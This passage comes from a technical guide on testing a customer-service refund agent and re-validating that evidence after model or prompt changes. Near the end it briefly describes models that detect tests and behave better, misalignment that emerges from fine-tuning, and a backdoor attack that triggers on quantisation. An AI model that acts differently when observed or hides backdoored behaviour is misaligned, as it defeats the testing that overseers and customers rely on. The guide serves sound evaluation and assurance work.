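One of their examples is a prompt that asks for only the part-of-speech tag of a word in a sentence. Working from an inverse rule, the tool chose the word "play", which might lead a model to return two tags because it can be a noun or a verb. The refund agent's prompt might say never to promise a date for a payment. The inverse is a reply that promises one, which suggests a test in which a customer with rent due on Friday begs the agent to confirm that the money will be there.

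Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models. For comparison, they gave a model the same prompts and detailed instructions for writing tests, but no extracted rules. The PromptPex tests produced a higher average share of non-compliant outputs on all four models. The advantage was especially clear on gpt-oss, the most capable of the four, where the comparison tests were less effective at provoking failures. Inverse rules produced more failures than ordinary rules on every model.

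On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Some of the others filled gaps in it. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles into categories had no instruction for articles that fitted two categories, so the tool added a rule. The prompt's author can find such gaps by reading the extracted rules before running any tests.

These results support using PromptPex to look for faults. They don't provide a failure rate for real use, because the tool is designed to generate difficult inputs. Each test ran only once per model. The grader came from the same model family as the test generator, so the two might share blind spots. It checked whether replies followed the prompt's rules, not whether they were correct, so a reply could pass and still refuse a refund that the customer was owed. The tool handles single inputs without retrieved documents or earlier turns, so it could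 test only part of the refund agent.

### Running the test

The shop runs the acceptance cases through the route customers use, with a copy of the payments server so that no real money moves. It resets the accounts and the agent's memory between conversations unless the test is about what the agent remembers. Staff decide beforehand how to score a timeout or a reply the grading software can't read.

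Testers should keep the raw transcripts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of models debated which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it failed to read a first-round verdict, and it did not save the original responses. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from debate, so they treated the result as only suggestive.

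### How many cases a claim needs

If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound after a clean test is the failure rate at which such a run of luck would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 clean trials the bound is about 4.9%. The 6% quoted earlier for Srivastava's sixty trials is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. For larger tests the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

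The policy claim has a limit of 2%, so a test that allows no failures needs 149 conversations. Even a good agent will probably fail at least one of them. A larger test can allow a few failures and still keep the upper bound on the failure rate below 2%. The last column shows how often an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass.

| Failures allowed | Conversations tested | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
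|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 46% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 79% |

All five rules protect customers about equally well, since an agent that fails 2% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing any of them. The larger tests reduce the chance of rejecting an agent that is good enough. The shop has to choose one rule before testing starts. If staff start with 149 conversations, see one failure and then continue to 236, a bad agent gets two chances to pass.

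Stricter claims soon require many trials. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate just under that bound would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

The formula assumes independent trials. Running one prompt 3,000 times violates that assumption, because the results share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. If all 3,000 runs passed, the shop would know that the agent handles this one question reliably but learn almost nothing about how it handles the others.

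Suppose the shop runs 100 different prompts ten times each and finds 20 failures in 1,000 runs, a rate of 2%. If it treats the runs as independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.9%. Now suppose all 20 failures came from two prompts that failed every time. In effect the shop has tested 100 cases and seen 2 fail, which is still a rate of 2% but gives an upper bound of 6.2%.

Most real data fall between these extremes. Statisticians call each group of related results a *cluster*. If each cluster has *m* results and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same cluster, a common approximation for the effective number of independent trials in *N* runs is

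$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With ten runs per prompt and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if all the runs were independent. A simple correction is to average the results for each prompt and calculate the interval from the averages. If no run fails, the data contain no information about ρ, so a cautious tester counts prompts and ignores the repeats.

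Repeating a prompt shows how much the agent's answers to it vary, but for a given budget, new prompts do more to narrow the bound. The tester also has to watch for less obvious clusters. Fifty questions from one template form a cluster, and so may conversations with the same customer or during the same server fault. Zhao recommends recording these links when collecting the data so that the analysis can account for them.

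### Using a model as the grader

Reading 1,000 conversations takes staff a long time, so the shop may use a language model to grade them. The grader's mistakes then affect the measured failure rate.

Graders can fail to detect omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues' review of the use of such graders in medicine cites a study in which eight grader designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. They were good at detecting added or altered facts. Telling the graders to check for completeness did not solve the problem, but checking each fact in the source against the note helped. The shop's grader might likewise miss a reply that omits the condition that goods must be unused, so its instructions should list every condition to look for.

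Wording matters for graders too. In another study they cite, an audit of commercial note-taking systems, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. When a grader chooses the better of two answers, their order can also affect the choice. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers.

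Taking several votes from the same grader helps very little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. The smallest model that Yang and colleagues tested was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. Within that model family, errors on the same item had a correlation of at least 0.94. At that correlation, by the formula for clusters, five votes are worth barely more than one.

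The effect of these errors on the measured failure rate is easy to work out. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the grader flags and *a* the share of sound conversations that it flags by mistake. The grader will report a failure rate of

$$r = sf + a(1-f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{r-a}{s-a}$$

This is Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction, rewritten here for failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. One grader in their examples catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It would report a failure rate of 10.6% for an agent that really fails 1% of the time. Underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous for the shop. A grader that catches only half of the failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of sound conversations would report 1.7% for an agent that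 really fails 3% of the time, so the agent would appear to pass.

### Checking the grader against people

To estimate *s* and *a*, people have to grade some of the same conversations. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability statistics calculated from a grader's verdicts alone describe the test items and the checklist rather than the grader. Assessing the grader requires human reference labels or a trial of different wordings of its instructions.

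Abou Mrad and colleagues want several experts to grade without seeing the model's verdict or one another's. They cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Experts can also disagree for good reasons. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist supplied the answers. The shop can settle disagreements about simpler questions, such as whether the agent gave the right refund period, by checking the policy.

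Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which a grader agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, raises five false alarms and misses five unsafe notes. If those five were the only unsafe notes, the grader caught none. The shop should therefore report *s* separately. Because real failures are scarce, staff may have to write faulty replies to test the grader, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

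A precise correction also needs many human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, in one of their examples, about 200 labels would keep the interval narrower than ten percentage points, but the shop's whole allowance is two points. Even with a much better grader, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations, checking 200 sound conversations would leave about 1.3 points of uncertainty from false alarms alone.

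When failures are rare, it is often better for people to read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the others. Suppose the grader flags 12 of 1,000 conversations and staff confirm 6 as failures. They also read 300 unflagged conversations and find no failures. To reach 95% confidence overall, the shop calculates two bounds at 97.5%. The rate of flagged failures could be as high as 1.3%, and the grader could have missed failures in up to 1.2% of the rest. The total is 2.5%, so the agent does not pass, although it would have passed easily if people had read all 1,000 conversations and found only those 6 failures. If the plan had called for 600 clean reviews instead of 300, the second bound would be 0.6% and the agent would pass with a total of 1.9%.

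### When the grader changes

A provider can also update the grader without notice, so the shop needs a way to tell a stricter grader from a worse agent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers with human scores, and having the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes to the agent can't alter these stored answers, so if the grader's scores move away from the human ones, the grader must have changed.

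Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the grader, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, one scored after every five ordinary items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors scored a quarter as often, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each. It never attributed the change in scores to the system under test, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the main monitor checked only for falling scores. When Li gave the original grader stricter instructions, which lowered most scores, the best setting on the first dataset correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

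In the same experiment, an ordinary significance test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li used a method whose error rate stays within its stated limit however often the results are checked.

An anchor set can go out of date. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that its fixed cases can't show whether a grader still works on the conversations now coming in, so people should also keep reading some new ones.

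### Writing down what the result covers

The test report should let a stranger see what was tested and repeat it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks for several details that reports on model-graded tests should make explicit, including whether the score is corrected, how many human labels the correction used and which sources of chance the interval covers. For the refund agent, with made-up results, the report might contain these entries:

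| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Record 12 |
| Claim | The agent misstates the refund policy in fewer than 2% of refund conversations |
| Cases | 1,000 requests drawn at random from February's refund conversations, one per customer, each run once |
| Pass rule, fixed beforehand | Upper bound below 2% at 95% confidence |
| Grading | Dated model and instructions, version 3; staff read all 12 flagged conversations and 600 others |
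| Result | 6 failures among the flagged and none among the others; upper bound 1.9%; pass |
| Uncertainty covered | Choice of conversations and failures missed by the grader; not mistakes by staff |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, languages other than English, the Christmas season |

### Unfamiliar requests, rare failures and recognised tests

February's customers may not resemble December's, so the shop can work out how far the mix of conversations could shift before the test result no longer applies. In the earlier example, with failures in 5% of gift returns and 1% of other conversations, the overall rate reaches 2% when a quarter of conversations are gift returns. Staff can watch for that share in the logs. Weighting can't correct for a kind of request that the test left out, as Zhao notes, and a shop that has not launched yet has no logs to sample from.

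Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent trials without a failure, and someone would have to grade them all. Testers can concentrate on requests that seem likely to cause failures and then reweight the results, but this works only if they know which kinds of request those are. It is usually better to prevent the serious failure with a control outside the model, as the shop did by putting the €200 limit in the server's code, but no such code can check every sentence the agent writes about the refund policy.

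A model may also detect that it is being tested. Developers have seen models write, in their reasoning before answering, that a scenario looks like a test. Test conversations often contain clues, such as an order numbered 12345 or a customer who explains everything in one tidy message. If the model behaves better when it detects these clues, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a larger test will not correct it.

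The shop can remove the obvious clues by basing its tests on real conversations and using realistic records. It can also have people grade a random sample of live conversations and compare the failure rate with the one from the test. A large gap would be a warning, although a change in what customers ask could also cause one. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests may catch some cases, but a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

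None of this proves that a model behaves the same way outside testing. This is a serious problem for the claim that a model will not scheme, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well during the test. It matters less for the policy claim, which the shop can check against live conversations. The limit claim doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

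## Deciding which earlier evidence a change invalidates

Suppose the provider of the refund agent's model announces a retirement date for "halden-2-2026-01-20", and the shop plans to move to the successor. The shop has a folder of evidence about record 12, including 1,000 graded conversations and an engineer's reading of the payments-server code. Repeating all this work would be slow, but carrying every result over would mean answering customers with an untested model. *Change impact analysis* means working out which claims and which evidence a proposed change affects. It has four steps:

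1. **Name the changed part.** Staff write down the old and new versions of every item in the configuration record that will differ.
2. **Find the evidence that depends on it.** A *dependency* is a part of the configuration on which a piece of evidence relies. This step is quick if staff listed the dependencies when they filed the evidence, and slow if they have to reconstruct them.
3. **Mark each item** as unaffected, to be reviewed, to be retested or invalid.
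4. **Carry the marks up to the claims**, and from there to the decision that allowed the agent to answer customers.

For the new model, the shop's analysis might look like this (the entries are made up):

| Evidence about record 12 | What it relies on | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graded conversations | Model, prompt, policy documents, grader | Invalid |
| Engineer's reading of the server code | Server code, permissions | Unaffected |
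| Over-limit requests sent straight to the server | Server code, permissions | Unaffected |
| Check of how many failures the grader catches | Grader, its instructions, the kind of replies it reads | Review |
| Reference answers for detecting silent changes | Model, provider's service | Invalid |

The grader check is the hardest row to mark because the grader hasn't changed, but staff measured its error rates on the old model's replies. If the new model makes subtler mistakes, the grader may miss more of them, so staff have to read some of the new replies before the shop relies on the old error rates.

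Changes outside the software can also invalidate earlier evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes new users, new tasks, incidents and newly discovered hazards among the changes that call for impact analysis. When the shop opens in a second country, the mix of requests changes, and the 1,000 conversations depend on that mix too.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted engineering, lists nine kinds of dependency: source code, requirements, policy, environment, tools, models, datasets, hardware and authority. A new compiler may invalidate tests of a device's built-in software without affecting approval of the requirements. A new model may invalidate a review that the old model helped with, but not a cryptographically verified record of how engineers built the software.

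Under this scheme, a team may reuse evidence only if the list of what that evidence depends on is complete and nothing on the list has changed. The result can also be "unknown", which the shop would need if its monitoring raised an alarm and the provider refused to explain.

Impact analysis can mark too much or too little of an assurance case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that uses an engineering model of the system to mark parts of the case for reuse, rechecking or revision. The method finds every affected part but also raises false alarms. Annable and colleagues have people inspect the results of a similar method to remove the false alarms.

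Wrongly marking evidence as invalid leads to an unnecessary test. Missing a dependency is more dangerous because nobody rechecks the affected evidence. Even a complete method can only follow connections that somebody has recorded.

### The Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava turns these steps into a register with fixed fields and rules in his R-BED framework. He is an independent researcher working alone, and his paper is a preprint dated November 2026. Its refund-agent example is synthetic, and nobody has validated the register or any other part of the framework. The only software for the register is a demonstration script that recalculates the example.

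Each entry in the register covers one piece of evidence. It holds:

- the claim, with pointers to the test and its traces
- the exact configuration tested, the operating conditions and the date
- the owner of the evidence and the uncertainty of the result
- a date for review and, optionally, a date on which the evidence expires
- the events that invalidate the evidence and the reassessment they require
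- the components on which it depends, each rated critical, relevant or peripheral
- whether the authorisation to operate the system relies on it

When something changes, the team names the component and rates the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. A default table then gives the result, and Srivastava allows organisations to make it stricter:

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
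|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the team only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but it cannot support new decisions until somebody reruns the test. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports the claim.

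Six rules govern the register:

- **E1.** Only declared dependencies count. If an entry declares none, any change larger than a patch sends the evidence for retesting.
- **E2.** A claim whose evidence is invalid becomes "Unresolved". A claim whose evidence needs a retest stays "Supported" until the deadline, but the team can't use it to give the system more authority.
- **E3.** If the authorisation relies on evidence marked "retest" or "invalid", the responsible person must review the authorisation. The register only reports that a decision is due.
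- **E4.** The authorisation cannot outlast the expiry date of any evidence on which it relies.
- **E5.** Every supported claim about a high-consequence harm needs at least one entry, and expired evidence cannot support it.
- **E6.** The register doesn't model the accumulation of many patches, so an organisation should set its own limit on them.

"Unresolved" means the team no longer has evidence of whether the system got better or worse. The new model may well be better than the old one.

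In Srivastava's synthetic example, the team has four pieces of evidence. In one test, the team forces over-limit refund requests. Another test checks that the agent cannot reach other customers' accounts. The other two are drills for the monitoring system, one of which measures how quickly it detects a problem.

| Change | Over-limit test | Account-access test | Monitoring drill | Detection-speed drill |
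|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, patch | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Account-access control, minor | No effect | Retest | No effect | No effect |
| Model, minor | Retest | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Model, major | Invalid | Retest | Review | No effect |

A major model change invalidates the over-limit test because Srivastava rates that test's dependency on the model as critical. The claim that the server rejects over-limit refunds becomes Unresolved, and somebody has to review the authorisation. The detection-speed drill doesn't depend on the model, so the team keeps it as evidence.

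Marking the over-limit test "invalid" is odd, because the claim is that the server rejects such refunds whatever the model writes. If the team sent the forced requests to the server without using the model, a new model couldn't have changed the outcome, and "invalid" is a false alarm. The mark makes sense if the team relied on the old model to produce the requests, since a new one might format them differently. Srivastava says he chose the dependencies to reproduce a table in his earlier specification, so the example shows how the rules operate but not which dependencies a real team should declare.

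Rule E1 also has a gap, because it protects a team that forgot to list any dependencies but not one that listed only some of them. Suppose the shop records that the 1,000 conversations depend on the model and the prompt, but forgets the policy documents. When staff later replace those documents, the register will show "no effect". Srivastava reasonably calls an undeclared dependency a defect in the record, but the rules include no way to detect one. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* requires the list to be complete, which is safer if someone checks that it is. The shop could do this by going through all 13 items in its configuration record and giving a reason for each one it leaves out.

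### When a limit outlasts the model

The server enforces the €200 limit, so the shop can keep its evidence for that limit after a model change, but staff still have to confirm that the new version has no other way to move money. If somebody adds a tool for issuing gift vouchers at the same time, the old tests remain valid for refunds but don't cover vouchers.

How the engineer ran the test also matters. Sending over-limit requests straight to the server tests the server alone. If the engineer instead asked the agent for a €450 refund and saw no payment, that result is evidence about the server's limit only if the agent sent the request. The old model may have refused, in which case the request never reached the server.

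Even when evidence for a control survives, an estimate of risk that uses it may not. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from a failure as

$$P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm given failure}) \times \text{average severity}$$

A server check reduces the share of over-limit refund attempts that succeed, while a new model can change how often those attempts occur. The sixty clean trials put an upper bound of about 6% on the share that succeed. If the old model attempted an over-limit refund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the upper bound would be 6 completed refunds per 100,000 conversations. A new model that tried in 50 of every 1,000 would raise it to 300, although the server had not changed. Reading the code as well as testing it helps because an engineer who can show that no over-limit request succeeds doesn't need to know how often the model will try.

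### Validating every path the model could take

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proves a more general result for agents that analyse data to make a yes-or-no decision. One agent in the paper decides whether an online company should launch a new feature. The *null hypothesis* is that the feature doesn't improve sales, and rejecting it means launching the feature. A *false positive*, or Type I error, means launching a feature that doesn't improve sales.

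Software often limits what such an agent can do. An *allowed path* is a complete sequence of steps, from receiving the data to reaching a decision, that the software lets the model take. Suppose there are three paths: run test A and follow its result, run test B and follow its result, or hand the case to a person. The *any-path rule* is to launch the feature whenever at least one of the paths would lead to a launch.

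With made-up numbers, imagine 1,000 simulated trials of useless features. Test A launches 40 of them and test B launches 45, and 30 of those are the same features. The any-path rule therefore launches 40 + 45 − 30 = 55. A model that chooses between the paths can't launch more than these 55, however badly or deceptively it chooses, because each launch has to come from test A or test B. In symbols, if *R* is the set of allowed paths and $y_\rho(D)$ is the decision that path ρ gives for data *D*, then

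$$\{\text{agent rejects}\} \subseteq \bigcup_{\rho \in R} \{y_\rho(D) = \text{reject}\}$$

so the agent's false-positive rate cannot exceed that of the any-path rule. Once a team has validated this rule, it can replace the model, edit the prompt or change the temperature without repeating the validation. It is also protected if the provider changes the model without telling anyone.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the software must confine every run to the allowed paths, so an instruction in the prompt is not enough. Second, the model may choose a path but must not compute anything that enters the decision.

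The refund agent fails the second condition because its model supplies the order number and the amount. The shop could redesign it so that the server finds the order from the customer's login, checks the delivery date and calculates the refund. The model would choose only between requesting that calculation and handing the customer to staff. The shop could then carry its evidence about wrongful payments over to a new model, but not its evidence for the policy claim, because no short list of paths covers everything the agent might write to a customer.

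Testing each path separately is not sufficient, because the combined false-positive rate can be higher than that of any single path. Sun and colleagues combined two statistical tests that each had a false-positive rate near 5%, using the second whenever the first did not reject, and the combined rate was 5.87%. In the worst case the rates add up, so four tests at 5% each could give 20%. The guarantee on false positives is tightest when only one path can lead to a rejection and the others refer the case to a person.

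The result also covers only false positives. The researchers found that different models can choose very different paths given the same data and options. A new model might hand every case to staff without breaking the guarantee, so earlier evidence about the agent's usefulness doesn't apply to the new model. The validation also applies only to the kinds of data the team simulated.

### Six kinds of change

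Sun and colleagues use this and related proofs to derive a list of changes and the evidence each requires before deployment. They compare each new version with a *reference analysis*, a fixed standard procedure whose false-positive rate has a known upper bound.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot change any decision | New report format or logging | Proof that every decision uses identical code and inputs |
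| Keeps the allowed paths and how each one decides | New model, edited prompt | None beyond the earlier validation of the any-path rule |
| Can only replace a rejection with a handover | Stricter rule for asking a person | None |
| Rejects only where the reference analysis does | Extra check that can only veto | Proof from the design, after which the reference bound applies |
| Chooses among validated analyses using independent information | Choice fixed by the study's protocol | Validation of every analysis in the set |
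| Anything else | New input, new rule for excluding data | New validation on freshly simulated data |

A change of format or logging requires proof that the old and new versions agree on all inputs, which tests cannot provide. If an engineer rewrites some code and the new version gives the same answers in every test, the change still belongs in the last row.

A stricter handover rule needs no new evidence because it can't create a false positive. If the refund agent sends more doubtful cases to staff, for example, it can't make more wrongful payments on its own. But if staff can approve refunds in those cases, the shop has a new procedure involving both the agent and staff, and may need to test them together.

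Choosing among valid analyses is safe only if the choice is based on information independent of their results. An agent that runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and reports the first significant result will produce a false positive about 40% of the time when there is no real effect. If the study's protocol fixes the test before any data arrive, the rate stays at 5%.

A new input always puts a change in the last row, because it can create a dependency that didn't exist when the old evidence was collected. Sun and colleagues construct a version that would probably pass a full set of simulations but almost always be wrong in use, because its decision relies on a factor that the simulations held constant. Suppose the refund agent starts reading the customer's country, but every test conversation came from Ireland. The agent could pass all the old tests again, and the team still wouldn't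 know how it treats a customer in Spain. The team therefore has to add cases that vary the new input before retesting.

The table covers agents that make statistical decisions, and the proofs bound one type of error. A team can't use the table as it stands for a conversational agent.

The shop can apply the table's questions, such as whether a change adds an input, to the refund agent's replies, but it cannot apply the table's exemptions from testing.

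### Reassessing part of a case after retraining

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for machine learning in vehicles, drones and other autonomous systems. It has six stages: setting the scope, then assuring the requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, York researchers Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) note that current practice would require a team to repeat all six stages whenever it retrains the model. They propose *transfer assurance*, in which the team reassesses only the affected parts of the case.

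The name comes from transfer learning, a technique in which engineers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. The proposed process has three stages:

1. **Initial development.** The team builds the safety case and uses its assumptions to decide what to monitor. If engineers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for example, they need a monitor that notices when a child is speaking.
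2. **Change analysis.** When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to alter the model, people assess how this affects the safety case and write down their reasoning. They may decide to restrict how the system operates instead of retraining it.
3. **Redevelopment.** The team retrains the model, repeats the affected AMLAS activities and updates the monitors.

Suppose a team finds that its network needs to recognise a new subclass of object. The team has to justify the new data and labels, but it may not need to justify the historic data again, because retraining doesn't change whether the old labels are correct. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the fixed portions of the network might not need to be justified again either. That seems less secure for evidence about behaviour, because the output also passes through the retrained layers, so an accuracy score measured before retraining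 describes only the earlier network.

The researchers rely on human judgement for the impact assessment and admit that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn incrementally. Transfer assurance is therefore a plan for organising the work, but does not specify how a team would determine which behaviour a retrained model has kept.

### Small edits with large effects

All these schemes need somebody to judge what a change can affect, and the size of an edit is a poor basis for that judgement. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Huang and colleagues of an agent that tests hypotheses. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the agent's estimated false-positive rate on one benchmark from 0.082, which met the target of 0.10, to 0.780. At that rate, it wrongly rejects almost four of every five true null hypotheses.

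This is one result for two old models, and Haiku was the smaller of the two, so it doesn't show what a typical replacement does. But replacing a model may take only a one-line edit, and these two came from the same company and shared a version number, so a team using Srivastava's table could have called the change minor and the dependency relevant. The table would then have given "review", and the reviewer would have read a sound report about the old model and might have found nothing wrong.

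Knowing how a change works can be more useful than knowing its size. In the product-launch experiment by Sun and colleagues, one proposed update checked the sales data every day instead of once at the end of the trial. This raised the false-positive rate to 0.17, against a target of 0.05. A statistician would expect the increase from repeating a significance test as the data arrive, even though the update sounds like a change of schedule.

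Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, is harder to reason about. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on ordinary, harmless instruction data could make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the researchers altered the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

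The two training sets contained the same code, so comparing their size or subject would have given little reason to predict such different results. The shop therefore can't assume that fine-tuning affects only the topic of the training data. If its provider fine-tunes the model on delivery questions, the shop needs to retest it on refund questions too.

*Quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, can change how the model behaves, so a test of the full-precision model does not prove how the compressed copy will behave. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves after a user quantises it. Because this was a deliberate attack, it does not show how often ordinary quantisation causes problems.

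Sources differ on how much testing a small change needs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows targeted regression tests for minor changes and calls for a renewed evaluation only when core behaviour, physical authority or exposure to hazards changes. Badagi and colleagues want an evaluation run for every prompt change and a retest of every prompt after a model change, because models interpret the same instructions differently. For claims about what a model writes, the stricter rule seems right, since a team usually learns whether a change was minor by testing it. The first run can still be small if it is meant to find obvious damage before the shop pays for 1,000 graded conversations.

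Badagi and colleagues also advise against changing the model and the prompt together. If the shop changes both and the failure rate rises, staff won't know which change to reverse. The shop should first test the new model with the old prompt, and then test the new prompt separately. This order can make the new model look worse than it is, because staff wrote the old prompt for the previous model. A poor first result is therefore a reason to investigate before rejecting the new model.

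### What a declared dependency can establish before testing

The shop needs a stronger reason to keep relying on an earlier result than to stop. It can stop if the change could plausibly alter the result, since a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary test. To keep relying on the result, it needs a reason to think the change could not plausibly alter it. After a prompt edit, for example, the shop can keep a result about the server because the server never receives the prompt, but not because the edit was short.

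*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its pattern for systems that keep changing. It uses deductive arguments for the mechanisms that control updates and reversals, and inductive arguments, based on comparing versions, for the claim that a new version is as safe as the old one. An engineer can sometimes deduce from the design that a component cannot affect a result, but cannot deduce from a list of dependencies that two models will explain the refund policy equally well.

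A declaration is much stronger when software enforces it. Sun and colleagues suggest that each update declare the inputs its decision reads, and that software prevent it from reading anything else. The shop could give the code that calculates refunds only the price, the delivery date and the return date. Staff would then know that a change to the customer's message can't alter the calculation for the same order. They can't similarly restrict which parts of its prompt a language model uses, because the whole prompt can influence every word of a reply.

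If the shop has declared a dependency peripheral on staff's judgement alone, it can check that judgement by including a few tests that the impact analysis marked as unaffected each time it retests the agent. If any result clearly differs from the earlier one, the declaration was wrong or incomplete, and staff should correct it and look for other evidence filed under the same assumption. If none does, the shop has some support for its declarations, but only for the kinds of change it has made so far.

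## Routing a change to the right review

The impact analysis shows which evidence a change affects. The shop must then decide what work to do before release and who may approve the result. It needs several review routes, because a review thorough enough for a new model would delay a spelling correction for weeks, and staff would soon find ways around the review.

It could use the five in the table below. The agent's *owner* is the manager who answers for it, and the *test lead* runs the behavioural tests.

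| Route | A change enters if | Evidence required | Who approves | What makes the route stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Staff can explain from the design why it affects no claim | Old and new versions, and the written explanation | The keeper of the configuration record, who did not make the change | Nobody can give the explanation, or small changes have reached the shop's limit |
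| Targeted retest | Staff can name the replies or actions it could affect | Tests of those, plus a few others as a check | Test lead | A test fails, or one of the other tests gives a different result |
| Full retest | It could affect any reply | Every behavioural test, on the complete new configuration | Owner and test lead | The agent gains an ability that the old tests don't cover |
| Independent assessment | It lets the agent do more, gives it a new use or alters a control against serious harm | Revised claims and risks, and tests that people outside the development team have designed or checked | A senior manager who is responsible for neither the change nor the sales it might bring | A claim about serious harm fails or stays unresolved |
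| Refusal | It would break a rule that the shop won't give up, or the shop can't get the evidence | A written reason | Any approver may refuse | Nothing is stricter, but a revised proposal can start again |

Staff begin with the strictest route and stop at the first "yes":

1. Would the change break a rule that the shop won't give up, or is the necessary evidence impossible to get? Refuse it.
2. Does it let the agent do more, give it a new use or alter a control against serious harm? Ask for an independent assessment.
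3. Could it affect any reply? Run the full test.
4. Could it affect replies or actions that staff can name? Retest those.
5. Otherwise, record the change and the reason it has no effect.

For questions 2 to 4, "we don't know" counts as "yes". Question 2 is easier to answer if the shop keeps a versioned list of what the agent may do. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes AgentRiskBOM, a tool that lets reviewers compare permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies between versions.

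### What official guidance offers

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for cloud services that US federal agencies use. A change to the service's certification class requires a new assessment. *Routine recurring* changes, such as ordinary patches, need no formal notice. *Transformative* changes need notice 30 business days before work starts and again 10 days before, with further reports afterwards. Every other significant change is *adaptive*, and the provider reports it within 10 business days of finishing. The provider must also record how it classified each change and name the approver in its notices.

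The shop can't adopt these categories unchanged, because they mainly concern security and customers' data. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal data to a new service. A new model for the refund agent could meet that condition and still misstate the policy much more often.

Guidance for banks is less specific or doesn't apply. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced rules from 2011, but Srivastava notes that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines covering all forms of AI. The guidelines' life-cycle requirements take effect two years later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft included change management among the controls firms should apply in proportion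 to risk, as the law firm Rahmat Lim explains in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### Independence and the order of decisions

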